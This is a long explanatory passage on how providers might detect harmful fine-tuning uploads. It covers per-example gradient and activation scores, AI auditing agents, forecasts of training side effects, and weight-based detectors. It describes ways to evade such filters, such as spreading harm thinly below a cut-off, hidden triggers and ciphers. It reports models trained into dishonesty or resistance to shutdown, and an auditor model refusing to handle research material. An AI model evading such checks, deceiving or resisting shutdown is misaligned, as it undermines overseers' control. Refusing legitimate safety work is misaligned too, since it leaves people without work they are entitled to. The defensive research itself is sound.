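A provider might not want a public rule anyway. A database auditor can safely publish the row-space test because it makes no mistakes when its assumptions hold. Any practical rule for uploads will make mistakes, and publishing it would let an attacker search for them without sending the provider any suspicious files. Simulatability protects a secret value such as the vault code, but it exposes the check's weaknesses. Until providers have a rule they trust as much as the row-space test, they have reason to keep parts of their rules private and to limit how many times a customer can retry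 a rejected job.

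## Can a better score for each example solve the problem?

A content filter judges an example by its wording, but a provider needs to know how training on it will change the model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instructions and answers, and the models then refused fewer harmful requests. A year later He, Xia and Henderson found that some harmless examples weaken refusals much more than others, which suggested that a provider might find and remove those examples. But in 2025 Davies and colleagues found that defences that judge data points one at a time can miss harmful training, however carefully they judge each point.

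### Ordinary data that changed a model

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) found the same weakening in models that answer spoken questions. They trained three models on random samples of harmless recordings, then played them harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model | Before training | Trained on 25% of the set | Trained on 50% | Trained on 75% |
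|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 32.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |

On this test and a second one, the rate rose in 15 of 18 comparisons. Kimi-Audio's results are erratic, so the amount of data alone does not reliably predict the damage. Roh and colleagues also report 87 percent, but they got it by picking the harmless recordings closest to harmful content, which an ordinary customer has no reason to do.

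After training, the audio models could still recognise a harmful request but had stopped refusing it. Roh and colleagues think this sets them apart from text models, in which they say fine-tuning overwrites both abilities. However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, found the same split in a text model, Llama 3 8B. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its general tendency to comply had grown.

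Training can damage more than a model's refusals. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, such as AI programs that try to cheat it. In the system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic writes that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and that it was removed from the new model's training. Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated retail business, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

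Anthropic doesn't say how much dishonesty the training caused, and "contributed" allows for other causes. It mentions the case in a discussion of training environments, so the material may have been tasks for the model to practise rather than a file of examples like a customer's upload. Still, the company lost some useful skill along with the dishonesty, and a filter would force the same tradeoff on a customer whose examples taught both.

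### Measuring an example's push on the model

Scores based on an example's effect start from how training works. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the answers in its examples. The loss has a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Training moves each weight the other way. If *θ* stands for all the weights, *g*(*x*) for the gradient of example *x*, and *η* for the size of the step, then one step on *m* examples is

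*θ*(new) = *θ* − *η* × [*g*(*x*₁) + … + *g*(*xₘ*)].

Now let *S* be some measure of the model's safety, such as how strongly it leans towards refusing harmful requests. *S* has a gradient too, *s*, which points in the direction that would raise safety fastest. For a small step, the change in *S* is roughly the dot product of *s* with the change in the weights, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

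change in *S* ≈ −*η* × [*s*·*g*(*x*₁) + … + *s*·*g*(*xₘ*)].

Each example contributes one term to this sum, so its harm score can be

*h*(*x*) = *s*·*g*(*x*).

A positive score means that training on the example lowers safety. Under this approximation, the effects of the examples add up, as the salary totals did in the theatre example.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and one example would move them by (0.3, 0.1) and another by (−0.1, 0.4). If only raising the first weight does harm, the examples score 0.3 and −0.1. Training on both moves the weights by (0.2, 0.5), so the first weight rises by 0.2, which is the sum of the two scores.

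### GradShield

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns this score into a filter for fine-tuning services. A refusal often begins with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", while a compliant answer often begins with "Sure". *GradShield* therefore measures safety by how much more likely the model is to begin its reply to a harmful request with "I" than with "Sure". It computes the scores on the model before fine-tuning, using a single harmful request. One request seems to be enough, since its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others.

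The scores are only one part of the procedure:

1. The provider trains the model on the whole upload and tests its safety. If it passes, the customer gets it.
2. If it fails, the provider scores every example. If the scores form two clusters, it removes the higher one. Otherwise it removes the examples that score more than two standard deviations above the average.
3. It retrains the original model on the rest, then tests safety and usefulness. If the model is still unsafe, the provider removes more examples. If the model has become less useful, it puts some back.
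4. If no version passes both tests within a set number of attempts, the provider rejects the job.

In the main experiments, the upload contained 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, and the model was Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that the trained model answered without a recognisable refusal. Before training, the figure was at most 4 percent.

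| Defence | Openly harmful answers | Toxic conversations | No openly harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75 | 21 | 29 |
| Llama Guard | 7 | 11 | 53 |
| Adding 100 safety examples | 93 | 0 | 8 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Llama Guard, which judges the text itself, came close to GradShield when the harm was in the text but did badly when it wasn't. Scores like GradShield's are meant to close that gap. With GradShield, the model also summarised about as well as it would have with no defence. But mixing in some safety examples worked better than GradShield on the toxic conversations, contrary to Hu and colleagues' claim that their method outperformed all the others.

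With a second round of filtering, the filter handled uploads with a much higher share of harmful examples. When half the examples were harmful, the failure rate was 26 percent after one round and 1 percent after two. When 90 percent were harmful, it was 95 percent after one round and 25 percent after two. Scoring takes about as long as one pass of training, but it isn't needed for honest customers whose models pass the first test.

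The scores depend on the model used to compute them. When Hu and colleagues computed them on a model that harmful training had already compromised, the harmful examples no longer stood out. A customer could create this situation by building on an earlier tuned model. The provider could compute the scores on its own original model instead, but they would be a less accurate guide to training that starts from different weights.

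The earlier proof about per-example filters does not apply to GradShield, because GradShield's cut-off depends on the rest of the upload and its final decision depends on a test of the trained model. The proof would apply if a provider used only GradShield's scores with a fixed cut-off.

### Scores from inside the model

Gradients take a lot of computation, so other researchers use activations, the numbers a model produces internally as it processes text. LARF, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, first searches for the layers that matter most for safety by scaling each layer's activations up or down and measuring how the model's answers to a specially built set of prompts change. It then ranks training examples by how their activations in those layers compare with those of safe and unsafe reference examples.

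DataShield, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts with 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies and one that refuses. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of answer gives a "compliance direction". The method picks the layer where the two kinds separate most clearly, then scores each training example by how much further its answer lies along that direction than the model's own answer would. To save time, it estimates the model's own answer from the activations at the end of the prompt. DataShield took half an hour to rank 10,000 examples, LARF took ten minutes, and two gradient methods took three and a half and six and a half hours. DataShield has not been compared directly with GradShield.

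Zhang and colleagues checked the rankings on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of instructions and answers commonly used for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield ranked most dangerous, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 91 percent of the requests in one test. The figure was 37 percent after training on 1,000 random examples and 2 percent after training on the 1,000 that DataShield ranked safest. With LARF's rankings, it was 81.5 percent for the most dangerous examples and 9.5 percent for the safest. With Llama Guard's, it was 82.5 percent for the 1,000 most suspicious examples and still 67 percent for the 1,000 least suspicious. So a content filter could find many damaging examples in this set, but its approval was weak evidence that an example was safe to train on.

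Data labeled benign can also include questionable examples. One of the Dolly examples that DataShield ranked most dangerous explains how to fake a fever to get out of school. More often, though, DataShield gave high scores to open-ended questions with long answers, and low scores to classification and finding information in a passage. Filtering by these scores would remove a lot of good data for a customer who wants a model for brainstorming.

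A provider would more likely use the ranking to remove the worst part of an upload and train on the rest. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each set and removed the top fifth, with these results (percentage of harmful answers on the same test):

| Model and data | Before training | No filtering | LARF | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 15.00 | 14.25 |
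| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 62.50 | 60.00 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 39.50 | 32.50 |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 50.25 | 47.00 |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 34.75 | 26.75 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 52.25 | 51.25 |

The paper's unfiltered results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly match its results for a different method on Llama 3 on all three tests, so one set may be a copying error. The comparison also lacks a run with a random fifth of the data removed.

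Both filters helped in every row, but only Llama 3 on Alpaca, which had lost little safety to begin with, came close to its original safety. On Dolly, Llama 3 still failed 60 percent of the time. Removing the worst fifth of the data had undone less than a third of the rise in its failure rate. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the rankings, which could have missed damaging examples. But Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth in compliance to the "cumulative effect of all training samples", and if they are right, no filter that removes only the worst examples will fully restore a model's safety.

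### When small scores add up

Suppose a provider rejects any upload with an example that scores above 0.01. The scores already include the step size, and a total of 5 is enough to make the model comply with most harmful requests. Three uploads arrive:

| Upload | Examples | Score of each | Highest score above 0.01? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 100 | 0.05 | Yes | 5 |
| Spread out | 5,000 | 0.001 | No | 5 |
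| Large and well meant | 50,000 | 0.0002 | No | 10 |

The first two uploads have the same estimated effect, but the cut-off stops only the first because every example in the second scores a tenth of the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0005 would stop the second upload, but it would also reject a harmless file of twenty examples because one of them scored 0.001.

A relative cut-off does no better by itself. When the scores form a single cluster, GradShield removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the average. If the 5,000 scores form a narrow bell curve around 0.001, this removes about 2 percent of the examples and leaves nearly all of the total score. Only GradShield's safety test could then show that the model was still unsafe.

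The obvious fix is to limit the total across the whole upload. With a limit of 1, the provider rejects the second upload however thinly the harm is spread, just as an auditor of the museum's uploads could count digits across the whole file. The limit must also account for the training settings, since three passes through the data would roughly triple the effect. This additive kind of harm does occur. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which examples that each correlated slightly with some concept had a large effect when a model trained on all of them.

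The customer who submitted the third upload meant no harm, and nothing in it stands out, but its total score is twice that of the attacks. If the scores are accurate, training on it will make the model less safe, as ordinary training on Dolly did to Llama 3, so the high total is not a false alarm about the model. Refusing the job would punish an innocent customer, so the provider might do better to add safety examples and test the result.

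### When examples interact

A limit on the total works only if the separate effects of the examples add up to the effect of the whole upload. They don't for the vault code, where the four digits leak about 0.01 nats if counted separately but 9.21 nats together.

The same thing can happen with gradients. In the earlier model with two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at zero, the harm could instead be *u* × *v*, which is zero unless both weights change. Example *a* raises *u* by 1 and example *b* raises *v* by 1. At the start, changing either weight alone does no harm, so the gradient of the harm is (0, 0). Both examples score zero, and so does their total. After training on both, the harm is 1 × 1 = 1.

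Hu and colleagues' theorem shows where such effects go. They prove that the change in safety from leaving out one example is

*η* × (average score during training) + a remainder of order *nη*²,

where *n* is the number of training steps. The remainder is there because each example shifts the weights a little, so every later example acts on a slightly different model. Each of those differences is of order *η*², and there can be up to *n* of them. With a small enough step size the remainder is negligible next to a large score. But it can grow with the length of training, and if the score itself is close to zero, the remainder may be the larger of the two. The approximation is therefore least trustworthy for the faint examples that a spread-out attack would consist of.

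The theorem averages each score over the weights that the model passes through in training, whereas the practical filter uses only the starting weights. Recomputing the scores at every step would catch the harm in the two-weight model. Once *a* has raised *u* to 1, raising *v* does harm, so *b* scores 1. If *b* came first, *a* would get that score instead. The score therefore depends on which examples came before, and the provider has to train the model to compute it. If the steps are small, the recomputed scores add up to roughly the total loss of safety, but the provider could measure that loss by testing the finished model. The scores would mainly help the provider decide which examples to remove.

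Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiment is good evidence that examples interact in real training. The German answers were most common with a mixture of special and ordinary lists, and disappeared when all the lists were of one kind. Fixed scores can't produce that pattern, because if each kind of list had its own average score, the total would rise or fall steadily as the mixture changed, and the effect would be largest when all the lists were of one kind. The argument holds even if the German appears only once the total passes some threshold.

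Chance in training also matters. Some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected did not reproduce their side effect when the researchers trained on them again. The examples were the same both times, so scores taken from the starting model would have been the same too.

### Choosing the harm in advance

Even a perfectly additive score depends on which change it measures. In the first example of the two-weight model, training moved the weights by (0.2, 0.5), so the total is 0.2 for a provider concerned about the first weight and 0.5 for one concerned about the second. Real models have billions of weights, and a change that affects one kind of behaviour may not appear at all in a score built for another.

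GradShield and DataShield both measure a shift from refusing to complying. GradShield's measure relies on two words, but the filter still kept the failure rate to 7 percent when the opening words of the harmful answers were changed. However, Hu and colleagues assume that the provider's safety test is completely reliable, and they exclude attacks designed to evade it, such as those using a hidden trigger or a cipher. GradShield doesn't compute any scores if the trained model passes the first test.

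Neither method looks for dishonesty, so neither was designed to detect what happened to Opus 4.7. A provider could add a second direction by comparing how likely the model is to give honest and dishonest answers to the same questions. Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison, between answers that showed a behaviour and neutral ones, in part of their search for datasets with side effects. Adding this direction would take little extra computation, because the provider can compute each example's gradient once and compare it with many directions.

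Each extra direction also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless uploads, and the errors were independent, a hundred directions would together flag 63 percent of them. Combining related behaviours might help, since side effects often occur together. Ye and colleagues sampled 64 datasets, eight of which came from a search for data that makes a model resist being shut down, but 67 percent of the sample had that effect. The researchers suspect that training had simply made their small model more willing to engage with the questions instead of giving a stock refusal. DataShield measures something close to that willingness.

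Most providers would include honesty among the traits they check. But Ye and colleagues also cite a model that began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century after training on outdated bird names, and they consider the range of possible side effects too large to check.

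## How well do audits of the whole dataset and the trained model work?

An auditor who reads an upload before testing the model can tailor the tests to that upload, but a provider with thousands of customers can't assign a human expert to every job. Egler and colleagues instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as an agent that could call software tools and choose each step based on what it had found so far.

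### How the auditing agent works

The agent had no special training for this task. Its instructions asked it to investigate one fine-tuning job and finish with a risk score from 0 to 10. It could use its tools in any order, but an audit with all of them runs roughly like this:

1. The agent reads examples from the upload one at a time. It would take too long to read a large file this way, so a cheaper model also goes through the whole upload in blocks of a hundred examples, copies out anything suspicious and writes a summary.
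2. The agent forms a hypothesis about what the training has taught. An odd instruction that keeps recurring, for instance, might be a cue for the model to stop refusing.
3. It puts the same questions to the original model and the tuned one, worded to suit the hypothesis, and compares the answers.
4. It runs a standard set of 330 harmful requests on either model, unchanged or adapted to the hypothesis, and gets back the percentage of harmful answers. It can write short programs to adapt the requests and decode the replies.
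5. It sets out its evidence and gives a score.

In one audit, a fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10 percent of the standard requests under an ordinary instruction, and to 84 percent under an instruction copied from its training data. The original model gave no harmful answers under the copied instruction, so the instruction alone wasn't enough to cause the harm.

An audit that only read examples and questioned the two models took about 24 steps and cost about $1, while the average training job cost $120. The other tools add to the time and cost.

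### The test

The eight harmful uploads fell into six categories:

- prompt-based jailbreaks
- harmful content in code
- a little harmful data hidden among ordinary data
- narrowly bad data that makes a model broadly misaligned
- hidden triggers
- traits that pass from one model to another through apparently unrelated data

The five harmless uploads included hard cases, such as insecure code written for teaching and examples in Kashmiri, a language with little training data. Egler and colleagues audited each upload 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of harmful uploads and 100 of harmless ones per set. An audit raised an alarm if its score reached a cut-off. The table shows the percentage of audits of harmful uploads that raised an alarm when the cut-off allowed a given false positive rate. AUROC is the same ranking measure as the AUC used earlier, where 0.5 is guessing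 and 1 is perfect.

| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading examples | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 | 0.849 |
| Questioning both models | 0 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.563 |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 | 0.788 |
| Reading, questioning and adapted requests | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 0.865 |
| The same, plus summaries | 0 | 4.2 | 59.5 | 0.811 |
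| All tools | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 0.811 |

Questioning the models without seeing the data was almost useless. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 percent of attacks at a 1 percent false positive rate, more than twice as many as when it only read the data. However, only reading the data gave a higher AUROC.

The two measures can disagree because AUROC averages the detection rate over every false positive rate, including rates at which the provider would turn away most of its customers. An agent with more tools can confirm an attack and score it highly, but it also finds more faults in harmless models. Some of those models then score higher than the subtler attacks, which lowers the AUROC. For a provider that can tolerate only a few false alarms, the detection rate at a low false positive rate matters much more than the AUROC.

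### One false alarm in a hundred

A 1 percent false positive rate in 100 audits means one false alarm. With all tools and a cut-off of 9, the agent raised 90 correct alarms and one false one. Raising the cut-off to exclude the false alarm would leave only ten of the correct ones, because most of the attacks the agent caught scored exactly 9.

The row above it in the table shows how fragile this result is. Only the tool for writing programs is missing there, and the results are nearly the same at a 5 percent false positive rate. At 1 percent, however, detection drops from 56.2 to 4.2 percent. The most likely reason is that a few more harmless audits happened to score 9, so I wouldn't use the gap to measure how much writing programs helps.

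The 100 harmless audits also cover only five uploads, and 20 audits of one upload are weaker evidence than audits of 20 different uploads. Suppose an auditor always flagged 45 percent of harmless uploads and never flagged the rest. Five uploads chosen at random would all pass about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. That is an extreme case, and Egler and colleagues included some difficult uploads on purpose, so the agent might do better on ordinary ones. They also chose the cut-off using the same audits they used to calculate the detection rate, which tends to inflate that rate.

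Some high scores for harmless uploads had a real basis. After training on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, one model answered an encoded harmful request that the original model had refused. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Ordinary training often weakens refusals in this way, and a provider would want to know about it without treating the customer as an attacker. Other high scores look like mistakes. The agent rated a dataset about proteins and disease as risky because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

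The agent could also flag uploads for the wrong reason. It did worst on traits passed through unrelated data, and when it caught such an upload, it had often misclassified a harmless formatting request as a jailbreak. In one of these audits it gave a score of 6, although the tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.3 percent of the standard requests, slightly less than the original model's 5.3 percent.

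### Ten harmful uploads among ten thousand

Eight of the 13 uploads in the test were harmful. In a real service the share is probably far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 uploads, ten of them harmful, and the agent performs exactly as it did in the test:

- attacks caught: 10 × 0.562 ≈ 6
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Only about 5 percent of the alarms are correct. In general, if *h* is the share of uploads that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

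share of alarms that are correct = *dh* / [*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)].

| Harmful uploads in 10,000 | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

If ten of 10,000 uploads were harmful, a provider that rejected every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped, and four of the ten attackers would still get through. The flags are much more useful for choosing which uploads people should review. Reviewers would examine about 106 uploads instead of 10,000, and a flagged upload would be more than fifty times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. At two hours each, the review would take about 210 hours.

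For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.056 percent with no loss of detection. Confirming with 95 percent confidence that an auditor had reached this level would take a far larger test, with about 5,300 harmless uploads and no false alarms. A large provider has enough customers for this, but it would first have to establish that their uploads were harmless.

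### Pooling ten audits

The agent's scores for the same upload varied from one audit to the next, partly because an agent can fixate on the examples it happens to read. Egler and colleagues therefore ran ten audits of a job and gave the results to another agent, which could read the full records and investigate further before giving the final score. Using only the tools for reading examples and questioning models, this method detected 49.4 percent of attacks with no false positives, while a single agent with the same tools detected 5.6 percent.

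Pooling costs at least ten times as much as one audit, but only about a tenth of the average cost of training. That seems worthwhile, although the finding of no false positives again rests on five harmless uploads. A false positive rate of 0.5 percent could easily have gone unnoticed in that sample, and it would mean 50 false alarms in the example above.

Pooling can average out chance differences between audits, but not an error that all ten share, such as failing to recognise a code. Even when Egler and colleagues allowed 5 percent false positives, pooled audits caught only 55.8 percent of attacks, and no arrangement in their test caught much more than 60 percent. They did not report results for pooled audits that used the full set of tools.

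A better model than Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025, might detect more attacks. The choice of model matters: with the same tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 percent of attacks and Sonnet 4 detected 20.3 percent. But a stronger model isn't always a better auditor. Egler and colleagues could not use Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the material. Attackers will also adapt. The researchers tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed.

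### Predicting side effects from the data

The auditing agent needs a trained model to query. If a provider could predict the result from the upload, it would save money and avoid creating a harmful model.

Identifying the behaviour a dataset induces is hard. Ye and colleagues had 21 researchers and a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, choose from eight behaviours for each dataset. The researchers scored 63 percent and the model scored 86 percent. Guessing would have scored 50 percent, because many of the datasets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour for which they had selected each dataset, the researchers scored 21 percent and the model 57 percent, against 12.5 percent for guessing.

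The more generous scoring overstates both results. Because 67 percent of the datasets induced resistance to being shut down, someone who always chose that answer would have beaten the researchers without reading anything. The model also usually chose it when it missed the intended behaviour, which explains most of the difference between its scores of 57 and 86 percent. The 57 percent score is therefore better evidence that the model had understood the data.

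The average also depends on the choice of datasets. Ye and colleagues picked ones that ranged from predictable to surprising, as judged by other language models. The researchers beat guessing by 24 percentage points on the most predictable datasets and by only 5 on the most surprising, so a different mixture would have given a different average. Every dataset also had a side effect, so the study gives no false positive rate. Most real uploads will have no side effect, and an auditor has to allow for that.

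*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined a question closer to the provider's, namely whether training a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. Training did so in about 22 percent of the test cases. When the researchers showed 17 frontier models a hundred examples from the dataset and asked them the question directly, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so some did no better than guessing. Models may therefore be poor at predicting whether a side effect will occur, even if they can often name it when they know there is one.

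Chen and colleagues did better by dividing up the work:

1. An agent searches the whole dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model and how common they are.
2. Another model reads the report and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each of 16 kinds of failure. The highest rating also serves as a measure of how broadly harmful the data is.
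3. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model already shows it.

This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 on datasets and models that the researchers had not used to fit the formula, and the test models were more capable than the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when the researchers gave it the same numbers. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the thorough reading rather than the formula, though the formula's probabilities were more accurate.

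The forecasts are still too unreliable to use for deciding who may train a model. The system classified 69.7 percent of test cases correctly when half of them had the failure. If it were equally often wrong on cases with and without the failure, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 9,990 harmless uploads in the earlier example. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number but miss more of the harmful uploads.

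A forecast may be more useful for deciding which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues applied their system to 1,000 examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had accepted from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. In multiple-choice tests, four models showed less misalignment when the examples flagged by the system were removed than when the data was left unfiltered. Results were mixed when compared with removing the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations, the advantage over no filtering was small enough to be due to chance.

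### Finding a pattern across examples

An auditor may need to compare examples as well as read them, as in the case of the theatre that rejected every job applicant over fifty. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A statistical test over the whole dataset then identifies the concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

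The list shows what training might reward, including unintended things, before any training happens. Bhalla and colleagues used the method to investigate Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and found that training on its preference data made a model easier to jailbreak. An auditor doesn't have to think of a pattern in advance, but the method can only find concepts that the autoencoder has a feature for. An ordinary upload has no rejected answers, so a provider would need something else for comparison, perhaps the original model's answers to the same prompts.

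### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the side effects of training from a model's activations, without training it. They ran the original model on the examples, averaged its activations at the end of each one, and added a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answered test questions. If the answers shifted, they expected training to shift them the same way. The method took between a tenth and about a quarter of the computing time of training.

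They tested it on data that looks harmless but gives a model a particular preference. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite, in percent.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The prediction was close for pandas and the UK, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. Even these results overstate how well the method would work for a provider, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best, which a provider can't do before knowing the outcome.

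They did not test mixtures of ordinary and biased examples, which a provider would most need to detect. A small share of biased examples would barely move the average. The average also contains no information about how examples interact during training, because each example contributes to it separately, as it does to a total of gradient scores.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, also use activations, but start from a known trait such as sycophancy. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait. An auditor can measure how far along that direction an upload's answers lie, or how far training has moved the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions found early in a model's original training still steer the finished model. If they also still work after a customer's fine-tuning, a provider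 could compute each direction once and use it for many jobs, though it would still have to choose the traits in advance.

### Comparing the model before and after

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tests for any meaningful change in a model's activations, without specifying a trait in advance. The method runs the same 10 to 30 prompts through the original and tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. A sparse autoencoder then separates the difference into features. The method discards features that seem to reflect only writing style, and the size of what remains is the score. Nobody has to supply examples of harmful behaviour or read the model's answers.

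Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless advice and trained a very small model, with half a billion weights, on the result. CANARY separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. Tests of the model's answers found no sign of the contamination until the harmful share reached 7.5 percent. CANARY did not flag models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text.

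CANARY's results warrant caution for several reasons. The effect was almost the same size at 1 percent contamination as at 20 percent, which is odd because Parekh's formula for the detection limit assumes that the signal grows with the share of harmful data. AUROC fell to about 0.82 on one of three other models, none larger than about two billion weights. It also fell, to between 0.82 and 0.86, with low-rank fine-tuning, a widely used method that needs fewer computing resources because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The harmful examples were also openly harmful, so the test doesn't show whether CANARY can detect harm assembled from examples that each look harmless.

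Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, tested CANARY on four models with seven to eight billion weights, fine-tuned with low-rank methods. CANARY's AUROC was only 0.548 at 1 percent harmful data and 0.650 at 5 percent. They rebuilt the method from its description because no official code was available, so differences in their version may explain some of the drop.

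Their own method, TRACE, uses only the weights. Bao and colleagues first train reference models on purely harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and record how each kind of training moves the weights. They combine the last two into one harmless reference. Given an unknown tuned model, they find the mixture of the harmful and harmless movements that best matches its own:

movement ≈ *a* × harmful reference + *b* × harmless reference, with *a* and *b* at least zero.

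The score is *a* / (*a* + *b*). In a model with two weights, suppose harmful training moves them by (1, 0) and harmless training moves them by (0, 1). If a customer's training moves them by (0.1, 0.4), then *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4, so the score is 0.2.

| Share of harmful examples | TRACE, AUROC | CANARY as rebuilt, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.548 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.573 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.650 |
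| 10% | 1.000 | 0.768 |

TRACE seems to measure what the training taught, not just the topic of the training data. Its scores stayed low when the researchers kept the harmful requests but replaced the answers with refusals. But each of these results comes from only ten harmful and ten harmless models per base model, too few to measure a false positive rate of 1 percent. The examples were openly harmful here too.

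TRACE also depends on having a reference for the right kind of harm. On models with hidden triggers, its AUROC was 0.232, which means it usually ranked harmless models as more suspicious than harmful ones. Adding a reference built from 24 models with such triggers raised the AUROC to 0.721. A provider can add references as it learns of new attacks, but a new kind of attack may go unnoticed until it has a reference.

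All these results come from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave, and the training method affects how easy the behaviour is to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that were given the same hidden behaviour using training data generated in two ways. One way consistently made the behaviour harder to read from the models' internals, though the size of the difference varied widely. A detector's score on one set of test models may therefore be a poor guide to its score on real uploads, even when the harmful behaviour is the same.

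### Auditing without the upload

TRACE needs no access to the training data, which would help when a customer builds on an earlier tuned model whose records are gone. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that needs neither the data nor the weights. It looks for a task in which training has planted biased content. The auditor gives the original and tuned models prompts from a long list of candidate tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token (a word or part of one). To pick out the suspicious task, the five most likely tokens at each position are enough.

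The auditor doesn't have to know which tasks the customer trained on, but the method assumes that the affected task is on the list. A provider could draw up the list from the common uses of its service, but it might then miss the task of a customer who trained a model for an unusual purpose, or of an attacker who knew what was on the list.

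## What do the undecidability results rule out?

The best audits in Egler and colleagues' tests missed about four attacks in ten. A stronger auditor might miss fewer. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that for some yes-or-no questions, no method gives the right answer in every case, and some researchers argue that this limit applies to judging a language model's inputs and outputs.

### Programs that judge other programs

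A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly on every input. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose somebody had a program, *Halt*, that always got this right. They could then write another program, *Contrary*, that runs *Halt* on *Contrary*'s own code, then runs forever if *Halt* outputs that *Contrary* will stop, and stops if *Halt* outputs that it won't. *Halt* is wrong either way, so no program can solve the halting problem for every input.

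Many other questions about programs are undecidable for the same reason. Suppose the museum wants a checker that can tell whether any given program ever prints its vault code. Take a program *H* that may or may not stop, and build a program *Q* that works as follows:

1. Run *H*, discarding anything it prints.
2. Print the vault code.

*Q* prints the code if *H* stops and never prints it otherwise. A checker that was right about every program would be right about *Q*, and so would reveal whether *H* stops. Since that would solve the halting problem, the checker the museum wants can't exist.

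Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this to every property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. The proof for "harmful" replaces the second step of *Q* with "run *B*", where *B* is a harmful program. *Q* then behaves like *B* if *H* stops, and like a program that does nothing if *H* runs forever. Doing nothing is harmless, so a perfect test for harm would again solve the halting problem.

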